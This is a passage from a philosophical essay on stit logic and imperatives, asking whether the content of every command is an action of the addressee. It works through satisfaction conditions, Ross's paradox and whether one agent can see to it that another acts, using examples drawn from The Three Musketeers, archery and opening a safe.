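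The last row looks like a difficulty. Belnap and Perloff speak of the order's content "for each moment", but d'Artagnan has no choices while asleep, so he cannot then be refraining from anything. If the order requires him to refrain at every moment, he violates it whenever he sleeps. The best reply is to treat "never" as adding a condition, so that the order requires him to refrain whenever he is able to sell. While he sleeps, the order is then neither satisfied nor violated, as with Vranas's conditional orders. Whenever he can sell, refraining is equivalent to not selling, by the theorem that refraining is not doing what one could have done. So whether the order requires refraining or merely not selling never affects whether d'Artagnan has broken it, only whether his inaction counts as compliance when he had no alternative.

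### Evidence from grammar

If commands always have agentive content, we should expect hearers to supply an action when the words describe only a state, and they often do. Condoravdi and Lauer observe that "Have the report in my mailbox by noon!" creates the same obligation as "I order you to have the report in my mailbox by noon". Having a report in someone's mailbox is a state, but the addressee understands that it is up to them to get it there. Similarly, "Know French by June!" can be an order to learn French, while "Know French!" is odd if the addressee has no time to learn it.

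Verbs that report orders behave in the same way. Ray Jackendoff and Peter Culicover argued in 2003 that verbs such as "order" and "persuade" call for a complement describing a voluntary action. If the complement describes something else, the hearer reads "bring it about that" into it. In "The general ordered the recruits to be clean-shaven by six", the recruits have to bring it about that they are clean-shaven. "The general believed the recruits to be clean-shaven" has no such reading. Reports of orders contain no imperative, so the "bring it about" reading can't be due to the imperative form. It seems to come from the idea of ordering or persuading someone. Donka Farkas had already connected imperatives in 1988 with a relation of responsibility between the addressee and the situation the content describes.

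Passive imperatives are a further test, since a passive normally describes what happens to somebody. Kaufmann (2019), in *Imperatives*, reports that they are highly marginal in German. The German for "Get bitten by a shark!" can normally only be a curse, but it becomes fully acceptable as a dare if the speaker stresses "you" and adds the particle *mal*, roughly "YOU try getting bitten by a shark, and then we can talk". So hearers tend not to hear an order when they can't find anything for the addressee to do. When they can find something, as in "Be examined by a doctor before you travel", they take the addressee to be responsible for arranging for it to happen.

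All this is compatible with a less ambitious explanation. Ordering people to be in states they cannot influence is usually pointless, so hearers may infer from the situation that the addressee has to act, even though the content is only a state of affairs. Condoravdi and Lauer defend a view of this kind, mainly on the evidence that speakers also use imperatives to express wishes, as in "Get well soon!", "Please, don't rain!", or "Be blond!", which someone might think on the way to a blind date. In these cases the speaker assumes that nobody addressed can affect the outcome. Kaufmann adds "Please don't have broken another vase!", which concerns something already settled when the speaker says it. Condoravdi and Lauer conclude that Belnap and Perloff's thesis about the content of every imperative is untenable.

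The objection succeeds against a thesis about all imperative sentences. Belnap and Perloff can still restrict the thesis to commands, and this restriction is not arbitrary, because speakers distinguish commands from wishes. As Kaufmann observes, if a woman hurrying to meet someone thinks "Please be in that room!", it would be wrong to report that she ordered him to be there. Greek speakers do not use imperatives for wishes at all. Kaufmann also notes that philosophers often define imperatives by their function, and so study the logic of commanding rather than the meaning of a grammatical form. However, the restricted thesis no longer holds regardless of force.

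Advertisements are harder to set aside. Kaufmann classifies "Win a drum!" as an invitation, and Belnap's list of constructions that require agentive content includes invitations. But nobody can see to it that they win a prize draw. Belnap could reply that the advertiser is inviting people to enter the draw, which they can see to, and mentions the drum to tempt them. This is plausible, but it means the content of the invitation is not what the words literally describe.

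Condoravdi and Lauer explain the addressee's part in commands proper without putting it in the content. On their account, a speaker who utters an imperative with content p becomes publicly committed to an action-guiding preference for p. Imperatives also carry a convention that the speaker need not do anything further to bring p about. If it is also understood that p won't come about unless the addressee wants it to, then the speaker, in preferring p, also prefers that the addressee adopt p as a goal and act on it. For wishes, this assumption is missing, so nothing follows about what the addressee should do. They even use Belnap's definition of choice to connect preferences with actions.

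In an example from Condoravdi and Lauer, a speaker cannot say "Be in the conference room in three minutes!" merely to get the addressee to sit still while the speaker carries them there. Condoravdi and Lauer attribute this to the convention that the speaker need not act. Belnap and Perloff could say instead that sitting still does not guarantee arrival, since the speaker might decide not to carry the addressee.

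Having a third person bring about the result, instead of the speaker, separates the explanations. Suppose a nurse says to a patient, "Be in the X-ray room in three minutes!", meaning only that the patient should lie still while a porter wheels the bed there. The nurse has nothing more to do, so the convention is respected, but the order still sounds wrong. This favours agentive content, though not decisively. Condoravdi and Lauer could answer that the patient will arrive whether or not the patient wants to, so the sentence can only express a wish. That answer is less convincing if the patient could easily climb off the bed.

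Commands with third-person subjects raise a different problem. Imperatives normally have "you" as their subject, spoken or not, but Roberts discusses "Nobody move!", and Roberts, in *Conditional plans and imperatives*, has "Somebody help me up!". If a robber shouts "Nobody move!" in a bank, the content is that each person x in the bank refrains from moving:

for every x in the bank, [x stit: ¬[x stit: x moves]]

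The content of an order for all the customers to keep still is not agentive for any one customer, because none of them can guarantee that the others will keep still. "Somebody help me up!" requires only that at least one of the people addressed see to it that the speaker is up, and its content is not agentive for any particular person either. Belnap states the restricted complement thesis for a single agent, so it does not strictly cover these orders. It is easy to extend, though, because the content of both orders consists entirely of claims about what the addressees see to, and neither could be satisfied by an event in which no addressee takes part.

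In other commands, the subject is not among the addressees. An officer may tell a sergeant, "Your men will be on parade at six." The subject is "your men", but the sergeant must see to it that they are on parade. Like the verb, then, the grammatical subject is an unreliable guide to what an order requires and of whom.

### Rival accounts of content

Other theories of imperatives often disagree with Belnap and Perloff less than it appears, because they describe different parts of a meaning that Žarnić calls "multi-layered". Some theories represent what the speaker wants, others what the hearer prefers or is obliged to do, and stit theory represents the commanded action. A theory conflicts with the restricted complement thesis only if it allows a command whose content does not require the addressee to act.

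Chellas's 1969 logic allows commands whose content is not an action of the addressee, because its imperative operator, !, can apply to any sentence. Chellas reads !p as "Let it be the case that p", which, as Žarnić notes, is closer to expressing a wish than giving a command. The alternative reading, "See to it that p", is explicitly agentive. Žarnić adds that we can't choose between the two readings by looking at a single sentence, and have to examine which sentences follow from which.

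Chellas's operator has a consequence that helps here. The formula !p is true if p holds in all "imperative alternatives", which are possible courses of events that share the actual past. There is always at least one. If p is settled, it holds in every course of events with that past, and therefore in every imperative alternative. So whatever is settled is commanded:

□p → !p

If p is "the sun will set this evening" and p is settled, then !p holds, even though nobody ordered it. Žarnić compares this to the Stoic ideal of desiring the unavoidable and asks whether it should be a theorem of logic.

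The result changes if we let the operator apply only to dstit sentences. When p is settled, [a dstit: p] is false on every history through the moment. It is therefore false in every imperative alternative, and since there is at least one, ![a dstit: p] is also false. Everything settled was commanded before the restriction, but now no one is ever commanded to see to what is settled, which is much closer to how orders work. The original theorem still holds, but only vacuously, because a dstit sentence can never be settled true.

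With Chellas's unrestricted operator, we can write both ![a dstit: p] and impersonal fiats such as "Let there be light!", as a defender of Chellas could point out. This is an advantage for a general logic of directives and wishes, but it is an advantage for a logic of commands only if some commands are impersonal, which Belnap and Perloff deny.

At the opposite extreme, Hector-Neri Castañeda held that propositions differ in kind from "practitions", roughly the things that people can intend or tell others to do. This satisfies the demand for agency from the start. Belnap objects that there is no way to construct a practition from an arbitrary sentence. Castañeda therefore can't take "d'Artagnan is in Saint-Cloud" and build from it what Madame Bonacieux told d'Artagnan to do, whereas stit does this in one step. *Stit and the language of agency* (Perloff 1991) compares stit with Castañeda's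 approach and several others, including Davidson's.

For linguists such as Roberts and Paul Portner, the content of an imperative is a property of the addressee. This identifies whom the order concerns, but a property need not involve any action. D'Artagnan has the property of being in Saint-Cloud at ten even if the guards carried him there. Portner can reply that agency comes in when the property is put on the addressee's to-do list, since people use such a list to decide what to do. Alternatively, we can choose an agentive property, such as seeing to it that one is in Saint-Cloud at ten. Property accounts are therefore compatible with Belnap and Perloff's claim that the content of every command is an action of the addressee, but do not imply it.

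Nate Charlow takes imperatives to express properties of plans. Only agents have plans, so on this view every imperative is directed at somebody who can act. But an agent can have the right plan and fail to carry it out. D'Artagnan could plan to be in Saint-Cloud at ten, fall asleep at an inn, and arrive there as the guards' prisoner. Whether he has done what the letter told him to do depends on his actions as well as his plan. In *The Meaning of Imperatives*, Charlow encourages work on theories in which an imperative determines a truth condition about what must or may be the case, but that condition is not the imperative's meaning. A stit sentence could form part of such a condition.

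In Kit Fine's "Compliance and Command" (2018), the content of an imperative consists of the actions that exactly comply with it and those that exactly contravene it. An action complies exactly only if all of it is relevant, so writing the report complies exactly with "Write the report", but writing the report while whistling does not. Fine therefore requires agency, but he objects to the normal form thesis because stit operators treat logically equivalent sentences alike. They give "Write the report" the same content as "Write the report, and either whistle or don't", whereas on Fine's theory different actions can comply exactly with the two. If he is right, writing every content as a stit sentence loses such distinctions. Belnap and Perloff might answer that they offered a normal form, not an analysis, and that the lost distinctions make no difference to who has to act. This answer is adequate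 for the restricted complement thesis, but not for the stronger claim that nothing except confusion is lost.

Hamblin's 1987 book also includes agency in its account of events, describing a course of events as a succession of states, together with the agents' deeds and the natural happenings that lead from one state to the next. An order can make the addressee responsible for a deed, such as writing the report, or for a state, such as the report's being on the manager's desk. In stit logic, both orders have the form [a stit: Q], where Q is "a writes the report" for the deed and "the report is on the manager's desk" for the state. Belnap and Perloff can therefore preserve Hamblin's distinction, but only by using ordinary verbs such as "writes" inside the stit sentence, because the operator itself does not specify the kind of deed needed.

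On Davidson's theory, an order to write the report would require that there be an event of the addressee's writing it. This works for orders that name an action, but "Be in Saint-Cloud" names none, so a follower of Davidson would have to add one, such as an action by d'Artagnan that results in his being there. The resulting analysis is very close to a stit sentence. The two approaches also agree about some unintended results. Davidson counts an event as an action if it is intentional under some description. If d'Artagnan boards a coach to Saint-Cloud believing that it goes to Versailles, his boarding is intentional, so it is an action of his, and it results in his being in Saint-Cloud. In stit logic, he has seen to it that he is in Saint-Cloud if his choice to board guaranteed it, whatever he believed.

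Davidson also proposed to express intention with the phrase "it was intentional of x that p", where x is an agent and p is a sentence. Belnap points out that this phrase takes a whole sentence as its complement and does not use Davidson's claim that actions are events. Davidson required p to say that x did something, which is the same restriction that Belnap and Perloff place on commands.

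## When such an order is satisfied

If the content of an order is that a sees to it that p, then a satisfies the order by seeing to it that p. But definitions of "sees to it that" differ on when this happens, so this section compares four possible satisfaction conditions: p alone, [a cstit: p], [a dstit: p] and [a astit: p]. In every case in the table below, the manager gives the order "Have the report delivered by five" at two o'clock, and the report arrives in time. The cstit and dstit columns concern what a chooses after receiving the order. The astit column shows whether, at five, a has seen to it that the report has arrived.

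| What happens | p | cstit | dstit | astit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guarantee:** a writes the report and carries it next door to the client | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Luck:** a has one chance to send it over a line that loses half of all messages, and it gets through | yes | no | no | no |
| **Bound to happen:** a system that a did not set up will send the report at four, and nobody can stop it | yes | yes | no | no |
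| **Already done by a colleague:** the colleague delivered it at one | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Already done by a:** a delivered it at one | yes | yes | no | yes |
| **Two guarantees:** a and a colleague each send a copy over a reliable line at the same instant | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If the content is only p, a satisfies the order in all six cases, even if a sleeps all afternoon while the system sends the report. The result under cstit is odder, because a does not comply by trying and succeeding over the bad line but does comply by sleeping while the system sends the report.

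Dstit and astit disagree only if a delivered the report before the order came. The definition of astit doesn't depend on when the manager spoke, so a choice made before two o'clock can be the witness. For orders, we should therefore require that the witness not be earlier than the order. This fits the fact that orders are about the future, which Roberts captures by including a future modal in the meaning of imperatives. With this requirement, dstit and astit agree on all six cases.

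Both a and a colleague, b, can guarantee p at once. Four histories are possible when they choose: both send the report, only a does, only b does, or neither does. The report fails to arrive only if neither sends it. If both send it, each one's choice guarantees p, and the history on which neither sends it meets the negative condition for both. The report would still have arrived if a had sent nothing, but the negative condition requires only that p could have failed.

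Belnap reports that Ingmar Pörn had earlier rejected a stricter definition of "brings it about that p", which required that p would not have been the case without the agent's action. Pörn, who found an equivalent definition in Kanger's work, instead required that p not be independent of what the agent does. Orders give us a reason to agree with Pörn, because if a manager gives two people the same order and both carry it out at once, the stricter definition implies that neither has complied.

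### Hitting a target

The verdict on luck is harder to accept. Suppose an instructor tells an archer, "Hit the target." The archer can take careful aim, shoot in a hurry or lower the bow, and the wind may be calm, light or strong when the arrow flies:

| | Calm (probability 0.5) | Light wind (0.4) | Strong wind (0.1) | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful shot** | hit | hit | miss | 0.9 |
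| **Hurried shot** | hit | miss | miss | 0.5 |
| **Lowers the bow** | miss | miss | miss | 0 |

None of these choices guarantees a hit. So if the order requires the archer to see to it that the arrow hits, in the dstit or astit sense, the archer fails to satisfy it even if the arrow hits the bull's-eye. The same problem arises for ordinary action sentences. "The archer hits the target" seems to report an action as clearly as "d'Artagnan rides to Saint-Cloud" does. But by the paraphrase thesis it is agentive only if it is equivalent to "The archer sees to it that the archer hits the target". The two aren't equivalent, because when a careful shot in calm air hits the target, the first is true and the second is false.

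Broersen (2011), in *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, calls it a shortcoming of stit theory that choices always succeed. His example is someone who chooses to open a door without knowing that somebody is holding it shut from the other side. He adds probabilities that represent the agent's beliefs about what others, who can include "nature", are choosing at the same moment. The chance of success of a's choice is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations of other choices that, together with a's, bring about p. For the careful shot, this is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Then a sees to it that p with a chance of at least c if a's choice has at least that chance of success. When c is 1, this is the ordinary guarantee, because the agent has to assign a probability above zero to everything the others can choose.

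Defenders of agentive content can use probabilities without giving up guarantees. Belnap and Perloff list them among the tools for interpreting sentences about one agent's getting another to act, and the same idea applies to an archer facing the wind. The archer can't guarantee a hit but can guarantee a high probability of one:

[a dstit: the chance of a hit is at least 0.9]

This is agentive, and it is true if the archer takes careful aim. But it is also true if the archer takes careful aim and a strong wind blows the arrow into the grass. The instructor would not agree that the archer had satisfied the order by missing, so the content must also include the hit:

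hit ∧ [a dstit: the chance of a hit is at least 0.9]

The conjunction gives the right answer for the careful shot in any wind, but it is not agentive. The archer's choice guarantees only the second conjunct, so the archer does not see to it that the conjunction is true, even when it is true. The defender must therefore accept either that an archer can satisfy "Hit the target" by missing, or that the content of some orders is only partly agentive.

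The second option is better because it preserves the point of the Saint-Cloud example, that nothing satisfies an order unless the addressee acts, and gives up only the claim that every content is equivalent to a stit sentence. Belnap should be able to accept this, since he calls "guaranteed by a prior choice" a useful approximation to "sees to it that" but obviously not an adequate analysis of it.

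We still have to decide how high the chance must be. A threshold of 0.9 excludes both the hurried shot that hits in calm air and a beginner's best effort that hits despite having only one chance in ten. Yet in both cases the instructor asked for a hit and got one from the archer's own shot.

Broersen defines an **attempt** without a threshold. A choice is an attempt at p if no other choice open to the agent has a better chance of bringing about p and at least one has a worse chance. Buying a lottery ticket can therefore be an attempt to win the jackpot. Some chance of success is not enough to make a choice an attempt, because the careful shot has a 0.1 chance of missing and would then also be an attempt to miss. If satisfying the order requires both a hit and an attempt to hit, the beginner satisfies it, but the hurried archer still does not.

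The second half of Broersen's definition may be enough by itself. On this proposal, a satisfies an order to bring about p if p comes about and some other choice open to a would have given p a lower chance. The hurried archer satisfies the order, because lowering the bow would have given p no chance.

Under this proposal, some lucky results still don't satisfy an order. In *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, Bentzen (2009) imagines that Black has connected a gun to a random number generator. The gun will fire at Peter if the generator shows 1 but not if it shows 0, and Jones can prevent the shot by pulling the plug. Suppose the police have ordered Jones to keep Peter from being shot, and Jones leaves the plug in. Even if the generator shows 0 and Peter is unharmed, Jones has not satisfied the order, because leaving the plug in made Peter more likely to be shot than pulling it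 would have.

The proposal also counts the order as satisfied when an arrow aimed at a crow glances off a post into the target. This difficulty is not new, because stit theory already leaves out agents' intentions. Speakers who want more than a lucky hit can say "Make sure you hit the target", which does seem to demand a guarantee, or something close to one. An archer who gets that order in a gusty wind could reasonably object. Further problems arise when the result depends on another person's free choice rather than on chance.

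### Orders to do what is already settled

The negative condition also causes trouble. In an example that Bentzen takes from Peter van Inwagen, a man is stuck on a horse that he can turn left or right but can't stop, and it will carry him to Rome either way. If somebody orders him to be in Rome that night, he complies under cstit whichever way he turns, but under dstit he cannot comply, so he would violate the order by riding into Rome.

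The same would be true of an assistant who receives an order at two o'clock to deliver a report that a colleague delivered at one. Neither definition gives a sensible answer here. The assistant has not disobeyed, but hasn't done what the manager asked either, and would naturally reply that it's already been done.

Vranas's account of conditional orders provides a place for this reply. Bentzen remarks that we might say that whatever is settled in a situation is presupposed there, as we usually presuppose that there is air to breathe. If an order to bring about p likewise presupposes that p is still open, we can treat this as a condition of the order:

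- satisfied: [a dstit: p]
- violated: ¬□p ∧ ¬[a dstit: p]
- avoided: □p

Exactly one of these holds on each history. The rider and the assistant both avoided their orders, neither satisfying nor violating them. This is close to Chellas's suggestion to state in a separate clause that the outcome was not settled. For orders like "Hit the target", we can replace [a dstit: p] in the first two lines with the weaker condition about chances.

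For an order with a deadline, the result can depend on when we apply the test. Suppose a plans to write the report at four, which would leave just enough time, but a colleague delivers one unasked at half past three. If we apply the test at two, a counts as having violated the order, because p was still open and a's choice did not guarantee it. If we apply it at four, a counts as having avoided the order, because p was already settled. The second result is fairer, because the order let a choose when to write the report. We should therefore apply the test at the last moment when a could have done the job. The assistant who went home ill at two gave up the last chance to write the report while it was still open whether one would arrive, and so did violate the order, though illness is a good excuse.

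The presupposition need not fail when the ordered state already holds, because that state may not be settled for the time the order concerns. If a guard is ordered at two to have the gate shut at five, and the gate is already shut, somebody could still open it before five. A guard who has the only key can satisfy the order by leaving the gate locked.

### Opening a safe without the combination

An archer knows what to do but can't guarantee the result. It is also possible to have a choice that guarantees the result and not know which choice it is. Suppose the manager tells a, "Open the safe." The lock jams after one wrong attempt, and a knows only that the combination is one of two birthdays, 0412 or 1704. In fact it is 0412. As far as a can tell, the present moment could be m1, where the combination is 0412, or m2, where it is 1704:

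| | At m1 (combination 0412) | At m2 (combination 1704) |
|---|---|---|
| **a dials 0412** | opens | stays shut |
| **a dials 1704** | stays shut | opens |

This table resembles the archer's, but its columns represent two different moments, only one of which is actual. At m1, dialling 0412 opens the safe on every history consistent with that choice. If agent a guesses 0412 there, a sees to it that the safe is open, in both the cstit and dstit senses, and so satisfies the order without knowing that the code is right.

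This depends on the combination being fixed before a dials. If a random device set it at the instant of dialling, the columns would be different histories through one moment, and neither choice would guarantee success, though a would feel just as uncertain. Broersen's probabilities do not capture this uncertainty, because they concern only what others choose at the same moment, so dialling 0412 at m1 has a probability of success of 1 even though a is uncertain.

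In one sense, a is able to open the safe, since a could dial 0412. Khaitovich (2022), in *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic*, calls this causal ability and writes it ◇[a stit: p]. In another sense, a is unable to open it. For a to be able in this second sense, there must be one kind of action that a knows would open the safe. Knowing about the causal ability is not enough. Agent a already knows that some choice would open the safe, because there is such a choice at both m1 and m2.

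The standard theory cannot express this condition, because a choice is a set of histories through a particular moment. Dialling 0412 at m1 and dialling 0412 at m2 are therefore two unrelated choices. As Bentzen notes, John Horty pointed out in 2001 that stit theory can represent individual openings of individual windows but has no way to group them.

Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, add **action types**, such as "dialling 0412", which an agent can perform at more than one moment. They use these to define a new operator, kstit:

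[a kstit: p] is true at m/h if and only if p is true at every m′/h′ where a cannot tell m′ from m and performs the same type of action as at m/h.

Then a is able, in the epistemic sense, to bring about p if ◇[a kstit: p] is true. At m1, a cannot open the safe in this sense, because dialling 0412 would fail at m2 and dialling 1704 would fail at m1. If a learns the combination from a colleague, a can rule out m2. Dialling 0412 then works at every moment a cannot rule out, so a becomes able to open the safe in the epistemic sense.

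Horty and Pacuit argued for action types using puzzles about bets on a hidden coin, which have the same structure as the safe. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018) replied in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* that the puzzles do not require action types. According to Khaitovich, Broersen's alternative is "it is possible that a knows that a sees to it that p", and the discussion is still open. The two proposals agree about the safe if we assume that a knows which number a is dialling, so the dispute matters little for orders.

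Satisfying an order to open the safe does not seem to require knowledge. If a guesses correctly, the manager can't complain that a has not opened it. Requiring knowledge would also mean that d'Artagnan did not comply with the letter if he reached Saint-Cloud by boarding the wrong coach.

Knowledge matters more for blame than for whether the order is satisfied. If a dials 1704 and jams the lock, a violates the order, since a different choice would have satisfied it. But a manager who knew that a did not have the combination could hardly blame a for this. Whether a acted because of the order is a separate question about motive. If a opens the safe in order to rob it, a still satisfies the order to open it.

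### Posting the letter or burning it

In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out a problem for any logic of orders. Whoever posts a letter makes it true that the letter is posted or burnt. So if an order also requires whatever follows from its content, "Post the letter" implies "Post the letter or burn it". But this inference seems wrong, because burning the letter would satisfy the second order.

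Bentzen shows that Ross's inference can be used to derive permission to do anything at all from any obligation. If you must post the letter, then by Ross's step you must post it or burn it. What you must do, you may do, so you may post it or burn it. People usually take such a permission to offer a choice, which means that you may burn it. Many logicians reject the step from "You may post it or burn it" to "You may burn it". Bentzen objects that this step agrees with how people talk, and blames Ross's step instead.

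Agentive content might be expected to help, since [a dstit: p] doesn't imply everything that p implies. Let l be "the letter is posted" and f be "the letter is burnt". If a posts the letter, a's choice guarantees l and therefore also guarantees l ∨ f, so the positive condition for [a dstit: l ∨ f] holds. The negative condition requires a history on which the letter is neither posted nor burnt. The table shows the results if a can only post or burn the letter, and if a can also leave it on the desk:

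| a's choice | [a dstit: l] | [a dstit: l ∨ f], if a must post or burn | [a dstit: l ∨ f], if a can also leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Posts it** | true | false | true |
| **Burns it** | false | false | true |
| **Leaves it on the desk** | false | (not possible) | false |

If a must either post or burn the letter, l ∨ f is settled, and a can see to it that l without seeing to it that l ∨ f. Dstit then blocks the inference. But once a can leave the letter on the desk, the inference goes through. In general:

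[a dstit: l] ∧ ¬□(l ∨ f) → [a dstit: l ∨ f]

People can nearly always leave a letter where it is, so the paradox remains. Cstit doesn't block the inference even when l ∨ f is settled. Bentzen credits the argument to Frank Veltman and adds that it also defeats the astit-based solution for imperatives that Belnap, Perloff and Xu give in *Facing the future*. The paradox also remains if the content is [a dstit: [a dstit: l] ∨ [a dstit: f]], which requires a to see to one of the two results in particular. Posting the letter guarantees this formula too, and leaving the letter on the desk would make the formula false.

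Bentzen's own solution applies "must" and "may" to types of action. Some of the individual actions open to an agent are good, and the agent must do something of a given type if every good action is of that type. For a type with two alternatives, such as "posting or burning", Bentzen considers pairs of good actions and requires each pair to contain an action of each kind. If every good action is a posting, no pair contains a burning. So the agent must post the letter, but it is not true that the agent must post or burn it.

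One can also reject the assumption that giving an order means also giving every order whose content follows from it. Somebody who posts the letter satisfies "Post it or burn it", but it doesn't follow that anybody gave that order. This answer is compatible with the restricted complement thesis, which concerns only the kind of content an order can have. The thesis allows [a stit: l ∨ f] as the content of an order, but does not imply that a manager who says "Post the letter" has given an order with that content.

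## Why one agent cannot see to it that another agent sees to something

So far, every addressee has had to carry out the order by their own choice. But the manager could also tell a, "See to it that the contractor writes the report." In ordinary English, a can do this by hiring the contractor, b, who then writes it. In stit logic, however, the obvious formula for the content of this order cannot be true. If a and b are different agents, then whatever p is:

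[a stit: [b stit: p]] is never true.

This holds for both dstit and astit, so nobody could satisfy an order with this content. Yet people give orders like the manager's, and others carry them out. Either one of the theory's assumptions is wrong or the formula is a bad translation of the English.

### When both agents choose at once

The proof is easiest to follow in the model of the report, where a can write it, pass it on or do nothing, while b works or idles. Suppose that a passes the report on and thereby sees to it, in the cstit sense, that b sees to it that q, where q can be any sentence. Passing the report on leaves open both h3, on which b works, and h4, on which b idles, so b must see to it that q on both. This requires q to be true on every history on which b works, because of h3, and on every history on which b idles, because of h4. These are all six histories, so q is settled.

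The same argument works at any moment where independence holds, because each of b's choices then shares a history with the choice a makes. If b guarantees p throughout a's choice, every choice open to b guarantees p, and p is settled. Conversely, in the cstit sense everybody sees to whatever is settled. So for two different agents:

[a cstit: [b cstit: p]] ↔ □p

This equivalence lets Balbiani and colleagues define □ when there are at least two agents. For dstit, the statement that agent a sees to it that another agent b sees to it that p is a contradiction. Agent b can see to it that p only if p is not settled, but if a guarantees that b does so, p is settled.

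Agent a also cannot see to it, in the dstit sense, that b does *not* now see to it that p. Whether b sees to something now depends only on b's present choice, and a's choice leaves all of b's choices open.

The result extends to groups. In the cstit sense, a group sees to it that p if its members' combined choices guarantee p. Sergot (2021) notes in *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit* that one group sees to it that a second group sees to it that p exactly when the members they share guarantee p by themselves. For example, the chair of a committee can see to it that the committee sees to it that a motion passes only if the chair's own vote guarantees that it passes. Two different individuals, treated as one-member groups, share no members, so one can see to it that the other sees to it that p only if p is already settled.

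### When the second agent chooses later

Acting before b does not let a see to it that b sees to the report either. Suppose a hires b at two o'clock, and at three b can either write the report or go fishing. Since b can still go fishing, a's choice at two did not guarantee that b would see to the report. If a had made sure that the report would arrive whatever b did, its arrival would be settled by three, and b would not see to it in the dstit sense.

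For astit, the proof uses the **witness identity lemma**, which Chellas proved. Suppose that p implies q, and that at the same moment a has seen to it that p and b has seen to it that q. Then a's witness is not earlier than b's. For example, if a's choice at two o'clock guarantees that the report arrives in colour, nobody can see to it at three o'clock that the report arrives, because its arrival is already guaranteed. The uniqueness of witnesses is a special case of this lemma.

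Now suppose that at five o'clock a has seen to it that b has seen to it that p, and that a's witness is at two. There are three possible times for b's witness:

- **After two.** "b has seen to it that p" implies p. By the lemma, a's witness for the first cannot be earlier than b's witness for the second, so this case is impossible.
- **Before two.** Then b's choice had already guaranteed p by two. Whatever happened afterwards, b would have seen to it that p by five. But a's choice needs a counter, a possible moment at five at which b has not seen to it that p, and there is none.
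- **At two.** Let m be a counter for a's choice. By independence, b could have made the choice that leads to m while a made the same choice as before. Since a's choice guarantees that b sees to it that p, b would have done so in this case too, and the first two cases show that the witness would again be at two. So that choice of b's guarantees p. But it is also the choice that leads to m, so b has seen to it that p at m, and m is not a counter after all.

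Belnap and Perloff give a shorter version that treats the last two cases together. Chellas's division shows more clearly that only the third case depends on independence.

### Acting through another

Chellas used these cases to prove a principle that he calls Q:

If [a stit: [b stit: p]], then [a stit: p].

He connects it with the legal maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se*, roughly "whoever acts through another acts personally". It does not relieve b of responsibility, since, by the success principle, b has also seen to it that p.

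For Chellas's 1969 operator, Q follows because "b sees to it that p" implies p and the operator is closed under logical consequence. Astit is not closed under logical consequence, so Q needs a longer proof. The first two cases are impossible, as before. In the third, a and b choose at the same moment, and a's choice guarantees p. It was also possible for p to fail, since otherwise b would not have seen to it that p. So a has seen to it that p. This argument does not use independence.

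Chellas was therefore disappointed when Belnap pointed out, in a letter of October 1990, that independence rules out the third case as well. Q remains valid, but only because its "if" clause is never true. For the same reason, it is also valid that if a sees to it that b sees to it that p, then a does *not* see to it that p. So Q does not explain why an employer should answer for what a contractor does. With cstit the "if" clause can be true, but only when p is settled, and then every other agent also sees to it that p.

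### What we would gain by dropping independence

Chellas finds it "bizarre" to deny that one agent can see to it that another sees to something, and asks why this should be impossible in a chain of command. He therefore wants to reconsider independence, though he attributes the impossibility partly to the negative condition.

Dropping independence would not help with a chain of command, however. A lieutenant chooses after the captain has chosen to give the order, and the proof rules out that case without using independence. Chellas would instead have to give up one of the assumptions behind the witness identity lemma, such as the assumption that there is no choice between undivided histories. Without it, the captain could choose at two between futures that do not divide until the lieutenant chooses at three.

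The other is the negative condition. Without it, sentences saying that one agent sees to it that another sees to something become true too easily. Suppose a sends the report at two over a reliable but slow line, so it is certain to arrive by five. At three its arrival is settled, so in the cstit sense everyone sees to it, including b. By sending the report, a would therefore have seen to it that b sees to its arrival. The captain wants the lieutenant to do something the lieutenant could have left undone, and the cstit reading does not require that.

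Dropping independence does make a difference when two agents choose at the same moment. In an example from Sergot, a and b are in the same room, and the doorway is too narrow for both to go through at once. There are three histories. Let r be "b remains in the room":

| What happens | [b dstit: r] | [a dstit: [b dstit: r]] |
|---|---|---|
| **Both stay** | true | false |
| **a goes through** | true | true |
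| **b goes through** | false | false |

If a goes through, b stays on the only remaining history. So a's choice guarantees that b sees to it that b remains in the room, and this could have failed, because b could have gone through instead. The sentence that the theorem rules out is therefore true.

The example generalises. If some choice of a's and some choice of b's have no history in common, then whenever a makes that choice, a sees to it that b sees to it that b does not make the other choice. For two agents, then, the theorem holds exactly when independence does. But in all these cases the sentence is true because a's choice has ruled out an alternative of b's. When a goes through the doorway, a blocks b's way, which is not what Chellas meant by getting somebody else to act.

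### Guaranteeing an act and preventing one

Belnap and Perloff agree with Chellas about everyday language. They accept, for example, that Queen Anne can see to it that d'Artagnan retrieves her diamond tags. They deny only that [a stit: [b stit: p]] is the right way to formalize this. They argue that if one person guarantees that something becomes true of another, the second person is not the agent of it. If d'Artagnan retrieves the tags by his own choice, the Queen cannot have guaranteed that he would.

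Some stit theorists therefore look for other formulas, in which agent a puts agent b under an obligation, forces b to choose between two acts, or makes it highly probable that b will act. Lorini and Sartor's *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* adds operators for the influence of one agent's choices on another's rational choices.

One agent can, however, prevent another from seeing to something. In one of Belnap and Perloff's examples, Count de Wardes sees to it that Madame Bonacieux does not keep her rendezvous, by having her kidnapped. They write this as [a stit: ¬[b stit: q]], where q is "Madame Bonacieux keeps her rendezvous", and point out that sentences of this form are often true. This is consistent with the earlier point about simultaneous choices, because the kidnapping takes away choices she would have had later.

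The Count can take away her option of going and so guarantee that she does not act. Taking away her option of staying would not guarantee that she acts, because if he had her carried to the rendezvous, her arrival would not be her doing. This difference comes from the negative condition and seems correct. It also answers Chellas better than a defence of independence would, since it applies to people who act one after another.

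### Whether simultaneous choices are independent

Independence still matters when people act at the same time, and Belnap calls it a "fierce constraint". Belnap and Perloff defend it against an apparent counterexample in which the four friends in *The Three Musketeers* have only a few pistoles. Porthos seems able to see to it that the coins repay a debt, and Athos seems able to see to it that they buy meals, but there aren't enough for both. Belnap and Perloff reply that if Porthos really can guarantee at this moment that the debt is repaid, Athos can't guarantee the meals by his own choice, because he needs Porthos to leave the money alone. They believe any genuine counterexample would be as peculiar as the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen phenomenon in quantum mechanics, in which separated events are each undetermined yet perfectly correlated.

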